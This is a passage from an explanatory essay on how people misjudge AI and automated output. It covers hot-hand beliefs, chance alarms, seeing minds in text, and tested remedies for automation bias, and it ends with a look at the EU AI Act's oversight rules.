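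Streaks in software output can also be real and have ordinary causes. A batch of badly scanned documents may cause a run of errors, and an update may end one. A run of errors is therefore some reason to look for a cause, but the run alone doesn't show that there is one.

### The same record from an AI, a person or a die

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested whether people read more into a machine's record than into a person's. The study recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after leaving out the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Each person saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They could earn a £0.75 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was right.

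Everyone saw the same records, but each group read a different account of where they came from. One group read that an AI model had been predicting share prices, and another that a person had. The third read that each record came from rolls of a die, where a success meant beating an unknown threshold that stayed the same throughout the record.

To measure how people reacted to past success, the researchers paired each record with its opposite. For example, they compared 11110101 with 00001010, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure. A person who always expected another success after the first record in each pair and never after the second would score 1, and a person who ignored the difference would score 0.

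To test the effect of timing, they compared records with their reverses. Some of these pairs differed in when a run of failures occurred, so a separate test used only records with runs of successes, such as 10101111 and 11110101. A positive score means people were more willing to count on another success when the past successes came late in the record.

| Supposed source | Reaction to more successes | Reaction to later successes | Reaction to a later run of successes |
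|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.560 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Human | 0.608 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Dice | 0.296 | −0.136 | −0.126 |

People didn't seem to think the AI had a hot hand. They trusted it more when it had been right more often, but a run of successes at the end made little difference. In one regression, a late run seemed to make them slightly less willing to rely on it. With dice, people expected a run of successes to end, as in the gambler's fallacy. Herold and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected streaks to continue when they saw a process as intentional, and to reverse when they saw it as random.

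The researchers conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", partly because a regression found a weaker reaction to the AI's successes than to the human's. A simpler comparison of each person's average found no clear difference (p ≈ 0.19). The simpler result is safer to rely on here because the regression accounts for differences in how willing people are to count on a success in general, but not for differences in how strongly they react to a good record. Omitting those differences can make a gap between groups look more certain than it is.

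Were any of these reactions mistakes? Trusting a source more because it has succeeded more often is not an illusion if the source's reliability is unknown, since the record is evidence about it. This is true even of the dice. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and a roll must exceed it. The chance of success on each roll is then *k*/6, with *k* anywhere from 0 to 5. After six successes in eight rolls, the chance that the next roll succeeds is

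$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(\frac{k}{6}\right)^{7}\left(1-\frac{k}{6}\right)^{2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(\frac{k}{6}\right)^{6}\left(1-\frac{k}{6}\right)^{2}}\approx 0.70$$

After five successes it is 60%, after three it is 40%, and after two it is 30%. All the records had two, three, five or six successes, so a perfect reasoner would have scored 1 for reaction to past success, but people scored 0.296. They largely overlooked a real pattern, perhaps because they thought that dice can't have a track record. An exploratory analysis fits this explanation, since people who did better on reasoning questions reacted to the dice records more as they would to an AI's.

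The formula depends only on the number of successes, so the order of the rolls should have made no difference, and expecting a run to end was a mistake. People who saw dice therefore gave too little weight to the number of successes and too much to the order.

It is harder to say whether people were wrong about the AI. Share prices are very hard to predict from one day to the next, so a sceptic might start out doubting that the AI beats chance as strongly as if she had seen it get 50 of 100 predictions right. Six correct predictions out of eight would then raise her estimate of its accuracy only to 52%. She should still count on the next prediction, as should someone whose estimate is 95%. Because people could answer only yes or no, the experiment can't show whether they believed in the AI too strongly. Herold and colleagues chose not to test whether people's beliefs were correct.

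After judging 24 records, people learned how many they had got right and chose an AI or a human as the source for one more. The researchers had picked the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half of the participants and mostly wrong for the rest. Among people who had seen the AI's records, 65% of the lucky half chose the AI, compared with 47% of the unlucky half. Among those who had seen a human's records, 25% of the lucky half chose the human, compared with 12% of the unlucky half. People seem to have credited the source, AI or human, with their own good luck. They had no way to know that the researchers had arranged it. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

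A streak can also persuade people to pay for advice. Herold and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto, in which people paid for predictions of plainly random events after seeing a short run of correct predictions. Anyone choosing between many programs is likely to see such a run. If 64 programs each guess at random whether a share will rise or fall on six days, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get all six right.

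### Alarms that chance sets off

Automated monitoring creates the same problem on a larger scale. Consider software that checks 40 measures of a business every day, such as sales in each region, and raises an alarm when one looks unusual. If nothing is wrong, each measure still has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *m* of them is

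$$P(\text{at least one})=1-0.95^{m}$$

| Measures | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 87% | 2 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

With 40 measures, the manager will see about 14 false alarms in an average week. She could probably think of a reason for each one, such as a public holiday or a competitor's sale.

How much should she believe a single alarm? Suppose each measure has a 1% chance of a real problem on any day, and the software detects 80% of real problems. The chance that an alarm is real is then

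$$\frac{0.01\times0.8}{0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.05}\approx 0.14$$

She may still be right to investigate the alarm, even though it would be a mistake to believe it. If checking an alarm costs £50 and missing a real problem costs £1,000, each check avoids an average loss of about £139, which leaves her about £89 better off after paying for it.

The measures are seldom independent in practice. If all 40 depend on the same faulty data feed, false alarms will occur on fewer days, but many will occur at once. This will look like overwhelming evidence of a crisis to someone who assumes the measures are independent.

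The number of alarms can be informative even when no single alarm is. Miller and Sanjurjo found that five of the 25 players they could test showed streaky shooting at the usual 5% significance threshold. By chance alone, an average of 1.25 players would pass, and the probability of five or more passing is less than 1%. This suggests that some players were streaky, but not which ones. When Ritzwoller and Romano applied the stricter threshold that testing many players at once requires, only one player passed. They argue that the evidence against chance is limited to him.

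Searching for connections between measures produces more false findings than testing each measure alone, because 40 measures make 780 pairs. If none of the measures are related, a program that tests every pair at the 5% level will report about 39 correlations. The reader may see only the strongest few and not know how many pairs the program tested. If she then takes them seriously, the cause is missing information rather than an illusion.

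People exploring data for themselves also report noise as a finding. In a 2018 experiment, Emanuel Zgraggen and colleagues gave participants a charting tool and artificial data, so the researchers knew which relationships were real. More than 60% of the insights participants reported were false. That figure depends partly on how many real relationships the data contained, so it may differ for an ordinary business dashboard.

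A reader can run into the same problem without charts. In the earlier example, someone notices that a program's last three mistakes all concerned Swiss companies. If she could compare reports on 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each of which applies to half of all reports, three randomly chosen reports would match on five features on average, and on at least one 99.7% of the time. She should treat the Swiss connection as a guess and test it on the next batch of reports about Swiss companies.

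### Expecting a reason behind an odd suggestion

People may also assume that a machine's suggestion follows some logic when it is just wrong. Beck and colleagues take this idea from a 2012 work by Lyberg and others on survey research, where one person assigns codes to answers and another checks them. A checker who sees an odd code may assume it fits some scheme and leave it alone. Similarly, a worker who can't find the software's emissions figure in the table may suppose that the software added two rows together or applied a rule she doesn't know.

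It is often sensible to assume that software has a reason for a strange answer, because much software follows fixed rules and some correct answers look wrong to a person who doesn't know the rule. In the emissions experiment, most workers misjudged the correct figure for purchased electricity. Trusting the software's logic a little more would have helped them with that figure but hurt them on the wrong ones.

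The assumption also affects what a reader expects next. An error caused by a faulty rule should recur in every similar case, but a one-off slip tells her little about other cases. A reader who thinks a slip came from a faulty rule may waste time looking for errors that don't exist or adjust later figures that were correct.

Beck and colleagues did not test whether people think this way. They could not observe what workers assumed about the system, and a worker might accept a wrong figure for several other reasons. The experiment by Herold and colleagues slightly supports the idea, since people treated an AI's successes more like a person's than like a die's. But it concerned how often the AI was right, not whether its individual answers had reasons behind them.

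An experimenter could test the idea more directly by replacing some of a program's suggestions at random and asking people to explain the odd ones. If they describe a rule where there is none, that is apophenia. She could then tell half of them about the replacements and see whether that half corrects more of the errors.

### Seeing a mind in the text

People have long reacted to conversational programs as if someone were there. Joseph Weizenbaum found this in 1966 with ELIZA, a program that mostly rearranged what its users had typed. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), in *AI and Semantic Pareidolia*, compares such reactions to seeing faces in clouds, which psychologists call pareidolia. By "semantic pareidolia" he means our tendency to attribute consciousness, intelligence and emotions to AI systems that lack them. He thinks several things are strengthening this tendency, including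 social isolation, companies' pursuit of profit and the progress of AI.

One objection is that the name assumes the answer to a disputed question. Everyone agrees that a cloud has no face, so anyone who thinks it does is mistaken, but there is less agreement about whether machines have minds. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that some experts think current chatbots aren't conscious, while others think the evidence is inconclusive. The paper adds that it is unclear when attributing consciousness to chatbots is rational and when it is delusional.

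Floridi's definition also groups together qualities that need different evidence. Researchers can test a chatbot's intelligence, at least in the sense of problem-solving, by giving it problems, but they have no comparable test for consciousness. A person who calls a chatbot intelligent may therefore be right even if it is not conscious.

A defender of the term could reply that the case against machine consciousness comes first, and that "semantic pareidolia" only names the mistake of seeing consciousness in machines. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, for example, Anil Seth argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Someone who accepts his argument can use Floridi's term consistently, but the term adds nothing to the argument.

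We can ask whether people read too much into the text without settling that dispute. By Bayes' rule, a sentence such as "I feel anxious" should change the odds that a system is conscious by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{conscious})}{P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{not conscious})}$$

A program trained on human writing might be just as likely to produce the sentence whether or not it is conscious. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the sentence should not change anyone's mind. Someone who became more convinced by it that the system is conscious would be making a mistake, even if the system were conscious.

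Some evidence suggests that wording affects people's judgements. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes research by Kang and others in which people rated text as more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions. The paper proposes varying such signs independently of the system's other properties to see which of them affect people's judgements. If the same system seems conscious in one writing style but not in another, people are responding to the style.

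The paper also cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most participants thought there was at least some chance that ChatGPT was conscious. It is reasonable to give a small chance to something experts haven't ruled out, so that result alone doesn't show an illusion. More frequent users gave higher estimates. Using ChatGPT may have changed their minds, but people who already felt that someone was there may also have used it more. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that there has been little direct research on what makes AI seem conscious. Ordinary users can't see how a system works inside, so they can judge only by its behavior.

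The practical danger in deciding whether to believe a machine report is treating its text as a witness's testimony. A summary might end with "I have double-checked these figures". That sentence would be good evidence from a colleague, because she would know whether she had checked and would risk her reputation by lying. A program's use of it is evidence only if the sentence appears more often in accurate summaries than in inaccurate ones. If 80% of a program's summaries are accurate, and the sentence appears in 60% of the accurate ones and 40% of the others, a reader who sees it should be 86% sure that the summary is accurate. If it appears equally often in both, she should remain 80% sure. An organisation can count how often the sentence appears in each group, whatever it thinks about machine minds.

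## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

A person who rejects every machine report will never accept a wrong one, but she will also lose the benefit of the correct ones. Her goal should be what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect and following only the correct advice. To test whether a remedy helps with this, an experimenter has to count how often people follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice and override wrong advice, the four outcomes listed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

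Suppose a program produces 1,000 reports, of which 900 are right, and an organisation tries two remedies.

| | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports rejected (of 100) | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Right reports rejected (of 900) | 45 | 54 | 90 |
| Reports accepted | 915 | 886 | 850 |
| Reports judged correctly | 895 | 906 | 870 |

Each remedy gets the reader to reject 20 more wrong reports, but B also makes her reject 45 more right ones, so she makes 25 fewer correct judgements than she did without any remedy. An experimenter who recorded only how many wrong reports people rejected would rate the remedies equally, and one who recorded only how many reports people accepted might think B more effective.

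Let *r* be the share of reports that are right, *a* the increase in the share of wrong reports she rejects, and *b* the increase in the share of right reports she rejects. A remedy makes her more accurate only if

$$(1-r)\,a>r\,b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{b}>\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The more accurate the program, the more selective a remedy has to be. When the program is right 90% of the time, *a* must be more than nine times *b*. It is 20 times *b* for remedy A but only 4 times *b* for remedy B. Remedy B could still be worth using if accepting a wrong report did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

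Agreement with a machine is a poor measure of reliance, because a person might have reached the same answer without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers therefore record people's first answers and count how often people switch. Recording a first answer can also change how people respond to the machine, so researchers have tested it as a remedy.

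### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Working out an answer before seeing the machine's should weaken anchoring, because people don't need to start from the machine's answer and have recalled the relevant facts without its influence. It also makes agreement more informative, because they can't have copied the machine.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of the three designs, in which they either answered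 first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but made no clear difference overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time with a forcing design. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions and a loss of about 5 points on the rest nearly cancel out. When the researchers also required the best substitute, the forcing designs scored 33% and the immediate suggestion 35%. (Extra decision time had a similar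 effect in the experiments on predicting students' results, where people who followed fewer wrong recommendations also followed fewer right ones.)

Answering first did no better than waiting or clicking, although dividing people among three designs might have hidden a modest difference. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, fully correct answers rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. People also found these designs more complex. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

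Later experiments have given little support to having people answer before they see the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those using only conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Clinicians who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference between the two orders could be chance (p = 0.22). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better (p = 0.026). The AI scored 87% alone, so keeping clinicians closer to their own answers was likely to lower their scores.

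*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested whether answering before seeing an AI's answer teaches people to judge evidence for themselves. In the study, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others looked at the evidence and committed to a judgement first. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without the AI's answer, and those who had started with the evidence showed no clear advantage. The AI was always right during practice, so the study could not show whether answering first protects people from an AI's mistakes. The groups also received different amounts of feedback.

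People who answer first can become attached to their answer. In the start-up experiment by Joaquin, people who had given an estimate hardly benefited from perfect advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. The more confident people were, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether each answer was right. This isn't necessarily a bias, because people don't know which answer is right and a confident answer usually deserves more weight.

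An organisation could itself combine the reader's answer with the machine's, so that her attachment to her own answer had no effect on the result. It would need records of both the reader's and the machine's errors to find the best weight for each answer. It would also miss anything the reader might notice by comparing the two, such as that the machine had read the wrong column.

### Asking what would make the report wrong

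In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for confirmation bias, using the earlier task with two studies of the death penalty. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The instruction to be unbiased made no clear difference. Those students still favoured the study they agreed with and became more convinced of their view. Considering the opposite result largely removed both effects.

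The method can also weaken anchoring. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting either a high or a low price. The suggestion influenced experts less when the researchers had asked them why it might be wrong. The selective recall explanation of anchoring predicts this, because thinking of reasons against a price brings to mind facts that don't fit it.

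For a machine report, the question is probably most useful when it is specific. Someone checking a figure for a company's 2020 emissions could ask how it might be wrong. The software may have taken it from the 2019 column, for example, which she can check in seconds. The questions have to be good, since the model-written research questions in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not improve accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several aids, including questions that prompt people to think critically about the AI's suggestion, and found that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

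A reader who looks for faults will also find some in correct reports. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and her search turns up an apparent fault in half of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. After she finds a fault, the odds that the answer is right should be

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fault})}=3\times\frac{0.3}{0.5}=1.8$$

The chance that the answer is right falls from 75% to 64%. If she rejected every answer in which she found a fault, she would reject 12.5 wrong answers and 22.5 right ones on average. When she finds an apparent fault, she should usually check further instead of rejecting the answer.

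Asking for too many reasons can backfire through availability. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it hard, and they judged the actual outcome to have been more inevitable than did people who had to list two. Similarly, a reader who struggles to think of ten ways a report could be wrong may decide that it must be right, so asking for one or two may be enough.

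### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

People who haven't seen a machine fail may be more likely to check its output if a warning reminds them that it can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether each contained more dark or more light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendations, then 25 without them. Among the first 60, the AI was wrong on all ten samples of one kind, which had a fairly close 60–40 split, and right on the other 50.

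| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors on these samples with the AI | Errors on the same kind of sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| | No warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
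| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI recommendations | 4% | 6% |

(The ranges cover groups whose AI either raised false alarms or missed the disease. The type of error made no clear difference.)

Vicente and Matute conclude that organisations should emphasise a system's errors more than its accuracy. Their evidence is thin. In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between the group told that 20% of recommendations were wrong and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Stating the same accuracy as an error rate or a success rate made no clear difference.

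The general warning worked in the second experiment (p = 0.005) but made no clear difference in the third while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped afterwards, because people who had read it no longer differed significantly from those who never had the AI, whereas people who hadn't read it did. But this evidence is indirect, and people with and without the warning did not clearly differ when compared directly.

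The warnings did pass the other half of the test, because people who read them made about as many errors as other participants on samples where the AI was right. However, all the samples were fairly easy to judge by eye. In the third experiment, participants without AI recommendations misjudged only 4% of the kind of sample that the AI got wrong and about 3% of the rest. Someone who can't check a report learns from a general warning that some reports are wrong, but not which ones. If she responds by rejecting more reports of every kind, the warning will work like remedy B.

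People could also know that the AI made errors and still follow its wrong advice. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. In the first experiment, people told nothing about its accuracy later estimated its error rate most accurately, at 22%, but they had followed its wrong advice most often. The group that had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and they put the rate at about 20%, but they still misjudged about a third of the samples where the AI was wrong. The researchers asked only at the end, so some people may have noticed the errors too late.

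### Raising the stakes

Higher stakes should make people try harder, which could reduce anchoring if people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon. Extra effort will help less if the machine's answer affects what they notice or remember. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring on a number from a wheel of fortune.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, had online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers answered, saw an AI's prediction, and answered again. Some got fixed pay, while others could lose part of a bonus for each mistake. A mistake lost them $0.80 of a possible $2 on half the reviews and $0.10 of a possible $1 on the rest. The final sample had 85 people, and another 76 did a version in which the AI also highlighted the words that influenced its prediction.

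In the first version, compared with people on fixed pay, people with high stakes correctly switched to the AI's answer slightly more often, and people with low stakes resisted wrong advice slightly less often. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to score higher and 1 means everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. In the version with highlighted words, high stakes no longer had a clear effect on correct switching. Final accuracy was 48% or 49% whatever the payment.

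Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves people's use of AI. But extra effort had little chance of improving accuracy in their experiment, because people could hardly tell real reviews from fake ones and the researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. The experiment therefore can't show how higher stakes would affect someone who can check a report.

More recent experiments with money at stake have had mixed results. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, penalties for wrong answers made people ask for the AI's help less often, but most still gave an answer instead of saying "I don't know". The chance of a bonus made no clear difference in the emissions experiment.

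High stakes may also make some people less careful about advice. Haduong and Smith cite a 2023 study of managers by Lior Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to use an algorithm's advice less well. An employee who fears blame may follow a program's advice because it gives her an excuse if things go wrong.

### Showing the machine's record on similar cases

An overall error rate doesn't show which kinds of cases the errors fall on. In the tissue experiments, the AI was wrong 17% of the time overall, but it was wrong on all 10 samples of one kind and none of the other 50. A reader who knew this could have rejected all the wrong recommendations and no others. Vicente and Matute gave people only percentages for all samples together, so their experiments don't show whether error counts for similar cases would have worked better.

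Such counts should help with availability, because the reader no longer has to judge by the errors she remembers. They should also help with conservatism, since she doesn't have to learn the machine's reliability slowly from experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of how a system performs among possible remedies for automation bias. Counts may also be easier to reason with than percentages, as they are in many probability problems.

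The cost is that narrower categories contain fewer cases. A program that was wrong on 3 of 10 reports about Swiss companies could plausibly have a long-run error rate anywhere from 7% to 65% on such reports. A reader who takes the 30% at face value may be seeing a pattern in chance. She can allow for this by treating the program's overall error rate *p* as if it came from *n*₀ earlier reports, then adding the *k* errors in *n* similar cases:

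$$\text{estimated error rate}=\frac{n_0\,p+k}{n_0+n}$$

If the overall rate is 10% and she gives it the weight of 20 reports, the estimate for Swiss companies is (2 + 3)/30, or 17%. The right weight depends on how much the program's accuracy usually varies between categories.

An organisation could also use the record to withhold reports that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, while others saw a message in place of each inaccurate one, saying that the model deferred to the clinician. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was there. Perhaps some took the message as a sign that nothing was wrong. A real program would also withhold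 some correct predictions and show some wrong ones, because nobody would know in advance which were wrong.

### When a machine report corrects the reader

Machines can also warn people about misleading numbers from other sources. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which a total of 390 people estimated the market prices of six used cars from real German listings. Only the first experiment, with 260 people, tested advice about whether the asking price was fair. Some participants saw a traffic light that compared the asking price with a model's prediction. The light was green if the two prices were within 10% of each other, yellow if they were within 20%, and red otherwise. Some people also saw a chart of how each feature of the car affected the prediction.

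Asking prices raised people's average estimate from about €9,400 to about €10,900. Some of that increase was a sensible response to evidence, because estimates were more accurate when people could see an asking price. An advertisement for garages priced at €60,000 is a better test of anchoring, because that price was irrelevant. The advertisement raised the average estimate by about €1,000 when there was no asking price, a barely significant result. It had no clear effect when people could also see the asking price, which suggests that a relevant figure can displace an irrelevant one.

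When the advice showed a green light, people's estimates were 35% closer to the asking price than those of people without help, or 49% closer if they also saw the chart. When it showed a red light, their estimates were no closer than those of people without help. Haag and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced anchoring on unfair prices.

The contrast between red and green shows that people used the advice selectively, as they should. But the red light did little to reduce the influence of an unfair asking price. People without help ended up about €5,300 from the asking price. The researchers' estimates imply that people who saw a red light ended up only about €460 further away, or €110 if they also saw the chart. Errors were on average €325 smaller with the light and €475 smaller with the light and chart, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers measured these errors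 against predictions from the model behind the light, which should have favoured people who followed it. The chart alone didn't reduce the influence of either the asking price or the advertisement.

A machine report can therefore steer people at least partly away from a misleading number, but they may rely too much on the correction. For example, a light that turned green for an overpriced car would draw buyers towards the wrong price.

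### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be enabled to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much (automation bias). The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define what adequate human supervision requires.

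The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Awareness alone does not reliably change what people do. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned people that a number they had seen might influence their estimates, and it still did. Telling people to be unbiased in the death-penalty experiment didn't work either. The general warning about AI errors clearly reduced people's mistakes with the AI in one of two experiments, but it was about the AI's fallibility, not the reader's tendency to over-rely on it.

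A 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues tested something closer to what Article 14 requires. Before a simulated flight, they taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. This made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss a problem when the system raised no alert. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error.

An overseer who remembers that she may trust software too much can recheck an alert, but without an alert, nothing prompts her to check. To find missed problems, she would have to examine some cases that the software didn't flag. In the earlier example of fraudulent payments, she would find one fraudulent payment for every 63 unflagged payments she examined.
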